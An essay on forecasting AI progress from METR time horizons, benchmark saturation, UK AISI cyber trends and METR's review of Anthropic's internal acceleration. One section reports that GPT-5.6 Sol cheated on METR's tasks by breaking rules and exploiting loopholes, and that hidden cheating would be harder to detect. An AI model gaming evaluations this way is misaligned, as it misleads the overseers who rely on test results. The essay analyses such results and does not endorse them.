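The rate of growth is much more stable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

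This answers part of Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be wrong by a similar factor and the doubling time would hardly change. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

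The doublings may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of tasks for AI vary more freely with the time they take people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with one of about 40.

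### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 an OpenAI model raised a problem that more long tasks alone would not have solved. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to pass. R&D World reports the three horizons that METR calculated:

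| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. With so few long tasks left, the estimate's upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

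METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A forecasting question on whether Sol's horizon exceeded 24 hours would have resolved "no" under the usual rule and "yes" under the other two. Even if the question had specified the usual rule, the result would have depended on how well METR could detect cheating, and detection gets harder if models become better at hiding it.

### The longer suite

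METR had already enlarged its suite once, for TH1.1, from about 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used for the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed longer ones as models improved. METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with both suites.

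The estimated horizons of individual models did change. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models had reached just over two hours by August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By April 2026 Lee was putting GPT-5's horizon at three hours. In the meantime METR had changed the tasks and corrected the fit.

Within months, the tasks in TH1.1 were also too short to measure the newest models. When Metavert checked METR's public log of new measurements on 6 October, it had no entry after 8 May, although companies had released several stronger models by then. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results from a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than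 the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. The exponential growth continues on tasks with checkable answers, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. That weakness matters more for what AI can do in real work than for how long a task the suite can measure.

Longer tasks can restore the upper limit, because the best models fail some of them. But the horizon is only as accurate as the human times, and METR had already noted that most of the longer tasks in the old suite had no timed human attempts. If METR has systematically over- or underestimated how long those tasks take people, it has also misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Proper timing is expensive. If three people each attempt a month-long task, METR has to pay for three months of skilled work, and some of them might fail.

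Adding longer tasks also helps only for a limited time. If horizons double every four months, making a suite's longest tasks eight times as long postpones the same problem by one year.

### Other benchmarks run out too

A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. In January 2025, Karnofsky already thought it was hard to create any durable benchmark (*AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, 2025). Test designers had moved from comparing specialised systems with ordinary people to comparing general-purpose models with experts, and the models were catching up with the experts too.

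The software-repair test SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a test can stop measuring the newest models. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in the year to January 2025. During the rest of 2025 it rose only to 80.9%. METR's time horizons grew faster than before in that period, but a forecaster who looked only at SWE-bench Verified might have concluded that progress in programming had nearly stopped.

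Scores often rise more slowly near the top of a scale because models have already solved the easier problems. Some of the remaining problems may also be faulty, for example because the automatic check rejects a correct answer. If 2% of the problems in a test are impossible to pass honestly, a score above 98% is a sign of cheating or memorised answers. These faults matter little when the best model scores 30%, but above 90% they may account for much of the gap to 100%.

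FrontierMath lasted longer. Its problems take expert mathematicians hours or days, and Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 25% in October 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Forecasters therefore need a different test to ask about the mathematical ability of 2027 models.

Sources disagreed about the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025. The AI Digest survey gave its participants a figure of 2%, Bengio and colleagues put it at about 10%, and OpenAI had announced about 25% for o3. The figures probably differ because some sources count unreleased models and companies' own test runs and others don't. Whoever runs the test also chooses how long the model may work and which tools it gets, and these choices can affect the score as much as a new model does.

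Benchmark scores depend on the harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. TIME attributes much of the progress on SWE-bench to better harnesses, and Marcus suspects that recent gains on METR's chart owe a lot to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and sometimes uses the company's own, such as OpenAI's Codex. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, but it means that two points on the chart can differ in both model and harness. Anyone forecasting a score is therefore also forecasting how good the harness will be.

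### Training for the test

Companies can also raise a score by training for it. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and most in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could hire contractors to write similar problems and train a model on them. One or two extra successes would then noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. The post did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but companies train for the subjects METR tests anyway, because they want to sell models that are good at programming and machine learning.

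The post used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon. The model solved roughly 60% of the tasks that take humans one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the six that take two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post speculated that Anthropic had avoided training on them for safety reasons.

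The post also claimed that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves produce the same trend, because METR's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider uncertainty intervals. This part of the criticism does not hold up. But the reply also shows that converting scores to hours makes progress look much more dramatic. One commenter noted that GPT-5 solved about 70% of METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, a five-point difference that roughly doubled the horizon.

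METR's March analysis provides a partial check on the claim that models are trained for the test. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public along with their solutions. Leaving these out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of the five public tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in a quarter of its attempts on two of these five tasks and in none on another. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt on two of those three tasks and in 86% of attempts on the other.

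Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. That seems plausible, but it addresses only whether the model was trained on the test tasks themselves. A model trained heavily on similar problems would also do well on METR's private tasks, so excluding the public ones would not reveal such training. METR's caveats make largely the same point. Any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, so METR would need more realistic tasks than the companies train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

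If companies keep training for a benchmark's subjects, its scores should keep rising fairly predictably, which partly helps forecasters. But a forecast of those scores can come true even if the models have improved much less at everything else.

### Forecasts that no test can settle

A forecasting question can also fail because nobody runs the test. METR's tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon, and METR publishes a figure only when it is confident in it. An evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, so a model released in mid-December may not have a result by the end of the year. The strongest models are among the most likely to go unmeasured, because their abilities exceed what the test suite can measure, and most forecasts are about those models.

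Question writers can reduce this problem by accepting a lower bound as an answer, so that a question about whether a model's time horizon will exceed 12 hours resolves "yes" once METR is confident that it does. They can also name a second test to use if the first is saturated, and say whether results from a new suite count. But a second test may measure something different, and none of this helps if every available test has the same ceiling.

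Cotra's forecast shows why the wording matters. Her January median and March guess are both above 16 hours, the point at which TH1.1 stops being reliable, so that suite could not show which was closer. TH2 has longer tasks and might be able to, but only if a horizon measured on a suite METR published ten months after her forecast counts as the quantity she was forecasting.

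## Why extending a trend by a few months gives such different answers

Even if METR's tasks had no upper limit, extending its trend from Claude Opus 4.6 to the start of December 2026 could give a time horizon of either 34 or 123 hours. Both figures use METR's own growth rates, and they differ only because METR calculated those rates from different sets of past models.

### A ten-month projection

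If a quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals, its future value is:

future value = present value × 2^(days / doubling time)

To extrapolate a time horizon, multiply it by two raised to the number of doublings that fit into the period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, 299 days before December 1, and its estimated 50% time horizon was 12 hours. In January METR had published doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At the 131-day rate, the horizon doubles 2.28 times by December 1, which multiplies it by 4.9 and brings it to 58 hours.

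| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 15 hours | 34 hours | 190 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 26 hours | 58 hours | 320 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 54 hours | 123 hours | 680 hours |

The outer columns start from the two ends of METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The projections run from 15 to 680 hours, but this range is not a 95% interval, because each end combines an unlikely starting value with the slowest or fastest rate, and nobody knows how probable each rate was.

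METR calculated these doubling times before its March correction, which made growth look slightly slower. The 12-hour figure already includes the correction. Poleg's *Old/New* gives later METR values, with data up to April, of about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. Using these values changes the projections only slightly, to 36 and 60 hours. *Old/New* has no updated rate for models since 2024, for which the correction would probably matter most.

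For most near-term forecasts, not knowing where the curve is now causes more error than not knowing how steep it is. Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope, because it doesn't matter whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is right for long-range planning, since the difference is less than half a doubling and moves the date of any later milestone by only five to twelve weeks. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider. It covers 3.6 doublings, or between 11 months and almost two years of progress, depending on the rate. Forecasts using the fastest and slowest rates would take about 19 months to differ by that much.

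The formula also produces a smooth line, but the real record rises in steps, each time a company releases a better model. If no company releases one for three months, the record falls a full doubling behind the trend, which doubles every 89 days.

### Choosing which models to fit

Fitting a trend to a long period includes more models, but many of them date from when companies trained models differently, while a short period reflects current methods but may include very few models. METR's first estimate of a faster recent pace, one doubling every three to five months, used only six models, according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*.

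The forecast depends heavily on which years the trend is fitted to. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, written when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, projected that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2030 if the trend from 2019 to 2025 held, but in 2027 if the trend from 2024 to 2025 did. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks and tested ten security professionals for comparison. Its results also depend on the starting year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

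The rate is uncertain even within one window. METR's interval for the doubling time for models since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, which turns the single projection of 58 hours into a range from 43 to 83 hours. METR gave no interval for the rate since 2024.

The estimated growth rate can also change when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, the old rate gives 80 hours for December and the new one gives 123. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It attributes the change in the trend since 2023 to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering an early point makes a fitted line steeper,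 as raising a late one does, so remeasuring a three-year-old model can change a forecast for next year.

### Curves that bend

All these projections assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. AI Futures Project thinks doublings may get shorter, which would make growth faster than exponential. People handle very long projects by breaking them into parts, keeping records and learning what they need along the way. A model that has mastered those skills might need few new ones to go from a year-long project to a far longer one. Doublings could also get longer if researchers have already made the easiest improvements. AI Futures Project allowed for both possibilities in its forecasts.

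Over a few months, the disagreement hardly matters. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes 131 days:

| Length of each later doubling | Horizon after 299 days | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 54 hours | 150 hours |
| The same | 58 hours | 220 hours |
| 10% shorter than the one before | 66 hours | 420 hours |

After ten months the three curves are 12 hours apart, far too close for METR's measurements to distinguish them. After eighteen months the highest is nearly three times the lowest. In the last row, the doubling times become so short that the horizon reaches infinity after 1,310 days, about three and a half years. AI Futures Project would not consider this absurd, since it doubts that people have a maximum task length in the sense that AI models do. A small change in an assumption nobody can yet test can therefore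 largely determine a forecast for 2029 while hardly affecting one for the end of this year.

### Why one chart is straight and another curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems to show steadier progress than METR's chart. Much of this difference comes from the units. Epoch AI models a benchmark score roughly like this:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. METR's curve has the same form, except that the logarithm of the time horizon replaces C. If C and the logarithm of the horizon each rise by a fixed amount every year, the ECI follows a straight line and the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

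The best ECI score has lately risen by about 15 points a year. If horizons double every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, each doubling corresponds to roughly five points. The projections of 34 and 123 hours are 1.8 doublings apart. That is about ten ECI points, or some eight months of progress, though the gap looks much larger when expressed in hours.

Neither scale gives an absolute measure of how much better one model is than another. On an axis marked in hours, each doubling adds more hours than all earlier doublings combined, so every new record looks like a leap. On the ECI, the size of a point depends on the curve that Epoch AI chose to connect capability with scores. Such choices affect the distances between models much more than their ranking. Forecasters can avoid some confusion by expressing their errors in doublings or months of progress.

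### A break that shows up late

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The April date is only an estimate, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

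A forecaster could not have seen this break at the time. Six months after it, the old and new trend lines were only three or four points apart, a gap that one unusually good model could produce. After eighteen months they were more than ten points apart, but by then a forecast made in April 2024 for the following year had already failed. METR's data followed a similar pattern. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave seven months as its main doubling time and noted only that growth might have sped up in 2024. By January 2026, METR's figure for the period since 2024 was under three months.

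The tests may account for part of the break. Around the time companies began training models to reason, test designers were releasing harder problems in mathematics and programming, the subjects in which reasoning models improved most. An index that adds such problems gives more weight to those strengths. Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks also found that the range between the horizons of GPT-4 and o1 was unusually easy to cross. The two measures therefore support each other less than they would if their designers had chosen unrelated tasks.

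Knowing why a trend broke helps forecasters judge whether the new pace will last. AI Futures Project quotes METR's suggestion that horizons grew faster because companies had begun to train models to take many actions in a row. METR thought this training would probably keep growth above the old trend but could also be a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Growth could also speed up again if AI accelerates AI research. A forecaster who extends the latest trend assumes that neither change will happen before the deadline.

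### An official trend overtaken within months

Within about half a year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, revised its trend for AI hacking ability and then saw new models exceed the revised trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. In February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

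Some of the revision probably came from using a different time window. The report described growth from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the February estimate covered only growth since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Lyptus Research's estimates for its two windows differ by almost the same ratio.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

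To check whether one unusual model had produced the 4.7-month trend, AISI left out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Using METR's software tasks, AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos included. So the February estimate described the past well, but the next models still exceeded it. The spring results also showed no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted, though the slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

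AISI was surprised again by Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build. It simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the announcement, adds that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

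A mistake in the setup makes this miss harder to judge. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models started with more access to the internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details. The problem they solved was therefore easier than the one AISI had designed. The result also can't be used to estimate a new doubling time, because it shows only whether the models succeeded on one network, not the length of task at which models start to fail.

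The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. But past scores would be unlikely to contain such evidence, just as they gave no sign of the speed-up before it happened.

### Whether public data can identify a rate of progress

In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) argues that the public record often cannot support the trends that forecasters fit to it. Costa collected evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and asked whether it could connect capability with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The other 35 systems were open-weight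 models, which anyone can download, and all of them had compute estimates but none had a METR horizon.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict capability from planned spending on computing power. It matters much less for the projection formula, which needs only horizons and release dates, and Costa accepts that a model based on release dates can be useful without compute figures. But without those figures, it is hard to explain a change in the trend. If outsiders could see how much computation companies used for reinforcement learning, they could test the argument that growth will slow once that amount can no longer rise so quickly.

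Costa also finds that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) come from METR, and rightly warns against treating them as 52 independent confirmations. But the percentage probably exaggerates METR's dominance. The record contains 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results. METR derives both horizons from the same curve, so it makes more sense to count each system once, which reduces METR's share to 26 of 45 (58%). Costa selected the systems for this analysis, and a collection with more results from AISI and Lyptus Research would give a different share.

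The audit's third argument concerns changes in the tests. Costa compared the logarithms of seven models' horizons on METR's old and new suites and found a slope of 1.21 (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would not change the doubling time. At 1.21, one doubling on the old suite becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so joining the two series would create a false acceleration.

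This result depends heavily on old models. METR's January table also lists seven models with horizons on both suites, and a line through those figures has a slope of about 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to about 1.03, so among the newer models the change of suite looks much more like a simple rescaling. Costa left out one model at a time and the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28, but this test cannot reveal the joint influence of two similar models, because one always remains when the other is removed.

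Costa is more convincing in arguing that seven models are too few to prove much. With seven, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it were about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured on both suites. The same problem arises with METR's latest suite, TH2, because METR would have to run many older models on the new tasks to show that the two trends can be joined.

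The audit does not compare any past forecasts with what happened, so it cannot show that extended trends predict badly. AISI and Lyptus Research also provide some of the independent evidence that Costa wants, since both found rapid growth, and faster growth recently, on their own tasks. But both used METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect all three sets of results.

### The case for trend lines

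AI Futures Project admits it is fond of straight lines on charts and defends them as a starting point for forecasts. A trend line summarises the combined effect of spending, research and competition, so the forecaster does not have to predict each one. It also helps guard against forecasts that are too high or too low. In 2025 it would have shown Greenblatt that an 8-hour horizon by August was far above the usual pace, and in 2026 extending the recent trend gave a better forecast than most of the LEAP panel did.

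But the long-run trend did no better than the panel. Extending a trend beat expert judgement only for forecasters who had chosen the recent window, and that choice also required judgement.

A written trend also shows when something unexpected has happened. AISI could recognise Mythos and GPT-5.5 as unusual within weeks because it had already calculated what the 4.7-month trend implied. A forecaster who expected only "rapid progress" could have taken the same results as confirmation.

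Forecasters can also extend several trend lines to see which questions depend on the choice of window. From a starting point of 12 hours, all three of METR's rates put the December horizon above Cotra's January median of 24 hours, so a forecaster could have called that figure too low without knowing which rate was right. Only the 89-day rate puts the December horizon above the 100 hours she guessed in March.

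## What outsiders cannot see inside the companies

A trend line can only include models that somebody has measured, and outsiders usually can't measure a model until its developer releases it. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of Anthropic's pace that also drew on models the company had trained but not released. Including the unreleased models made the recent trend look steeper and harder to dismiss as a single lucky jump.

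### What a forecaster would want to know

| Information | How it would help | What outsiders have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of internal models | They show roughly what the next public models will be able to do | Scores published at release or later |
| Training compute | It helps to separate progress from more computing power and progress from better methods | Rough estimates, or nothing |
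| Planned training runs | Their size and timing help to date the next large improvement | Announcements and press reports |
| Research efficiency, meaning the capability a company gets from each unit of computation | It shows whether researchers are still finding improvements at the same rate | Very little for closed models |
| Internal use of AI | It shows how much AI contributes to building its successors | Figures that companies choose to publish |

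The gap in compute data that Costa's audit documented is especially a problem for forecasters. When they see faster progress, they can't tell whether a company has found better methods or is just adding computing power more quickly, which it can do only until money or chips run short.

Companies also predict the results of their own future models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's report as saying that the data Anthropic shared with METR included forecasts of a future model's metrics. So when outsiders forecast how good Anthropic's next model will be, people at the company have already made the same forecast with much better information.

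### The release lag

Developers finish training a model some time before the public can use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased Anthropic models and when their training ended: July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. Model 2 had finished training more than three months before METR published its findings on 5 November.

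At double the earlier pace, those three months bring as much progress as six months did before. The best public score is out of date when it appears, because the company kept working while it prepared the release. A forecaster who takes that score as the present state of AI therefore starts too low, even with the right growth rate.

A constant lag would be fairly easy to correct for, but companies can change how long they hold a model back. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and a better one in April. If it releases the first after two months and the second after five, the public sees them six months apart instead of three, and progress seems half as fast as it was. If a company shortened its lag, progress would seem faster than it was.

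To put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the rest, METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Outsiders don't have those dates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, written after the release of Claude Mythos, Todd had to rely on a few public models that had come out within months of each other, and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

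The lag also affects outside reviews. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of that report appeared sixteen weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

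The evaluators received most of what the table above describes. They saw benchmark scores for internal models, training-compute figures, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. They also saw headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They interviewed about 15 employees and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

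METR had to rely on Anthropic's records for its review. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it could not rerun the tests to check their scores. Anthropic also withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The review covers only Anthropic, and a forecaster who wants to know how fast the whole frontier is moving has nothing comparable for OpenAI or Google.

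Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points on it before and after October 2025. Press accounts give different ranges for the acceleration because METR published several, each with a different meaning:

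| Estimate | Acceleration | Range | What the range means |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lowest and highest results |
| AECI, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | none given | |

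The range to quote for METR's conclusion is 1.3 to 3, which is wider than the confidence interval. Brinsa points out that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and omits, for example, uncertainty about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing the assumed distribution gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

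The 1.4 is harder to interpret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists it among the study's important limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports a related caveat from METR, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because acceleration is a ratio, a slow earlier period raises it even if the present pace is ordinary.

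### A jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic had already published a lower estimate, 1.7, in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the technical document a company publishes with a model. METR said its own estimate was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Both 1.7 and 1.9 fall well within METR's confidence interval. The internal models matter more for what they suggest about the shape of the curve than for this small difference. According to thezvi, one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the internal models rule that out. Brinsa claims only that they make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

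A forecast depends heavily on whether progress has sped up or made a single jump. Suppose Anthropic made 23 months' worth of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. It could have moved 1.9 times as fast all year, or progressed at the old pace and gained another 11 months' worth in one jump. The next year will bring another 23 months' worth if the faster pace continues, but only 12 if there was just a jump. To tell which happened, a forecaster needs several models from after the possible jump, and in the autumn of 2026 the most recent ones were available only inside Anthropic.

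### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up. The company was still adding compute, but no faster than before. An outsider without the compute figures could not have ruled out this explanation.

The team is much less sure what did cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

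If the overall pace is twice the earlier rate, the extra pace is 1, and 80% of that is 0.8, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. If Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year counts only AI's contribution, and the 80% is right, Anthropic reaches it when its overall pace is 2.25 times the earlier rate.

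METR thought Anthropic had been too reassuring in public. The company's August risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is less than double, but most readers of the public report would have imagined a considerably lower number.

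METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Cotra went further and thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A forecaster relying on the August statement would have had no reason to expect either judgement.

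### Anthropic's measures of its own automation

Anthropic publishes some figures about its internal use of AI, which are tempting to use in place of the missing data. A September 2026 company post on measuring the pace of AI development describes its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

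Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so part of the rise could reflect how Claude judges the work. The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude takes charge of a quarter of the projects but completes them no faster than people did, the index rises even though the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

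Forecasts based on the index depend on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches half of the work in early 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead internal research by the middle of 2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

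The amount of code is an even weaker guide. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines and ignores their quality.

The most dramatic figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions. On average, they reported an uplift of about 12 times from the company's most capable internal model, meaning they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that uplift for Claude Mythos 5.

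METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment from the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools are now far better, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But the programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for a similar error in the Slack polls would reduce twelve to eight.

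That would still be far above two, but uplift and acceleration can differ widely even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose people's own work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and the other 45% goes to waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If AI makes people 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the whole process takes:

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

The company then progresses twice as fast. A hundredfold uplift would raise the pace to only about 2.2 times the original. The 55% figure is invented to show that both numbers could be true at once.

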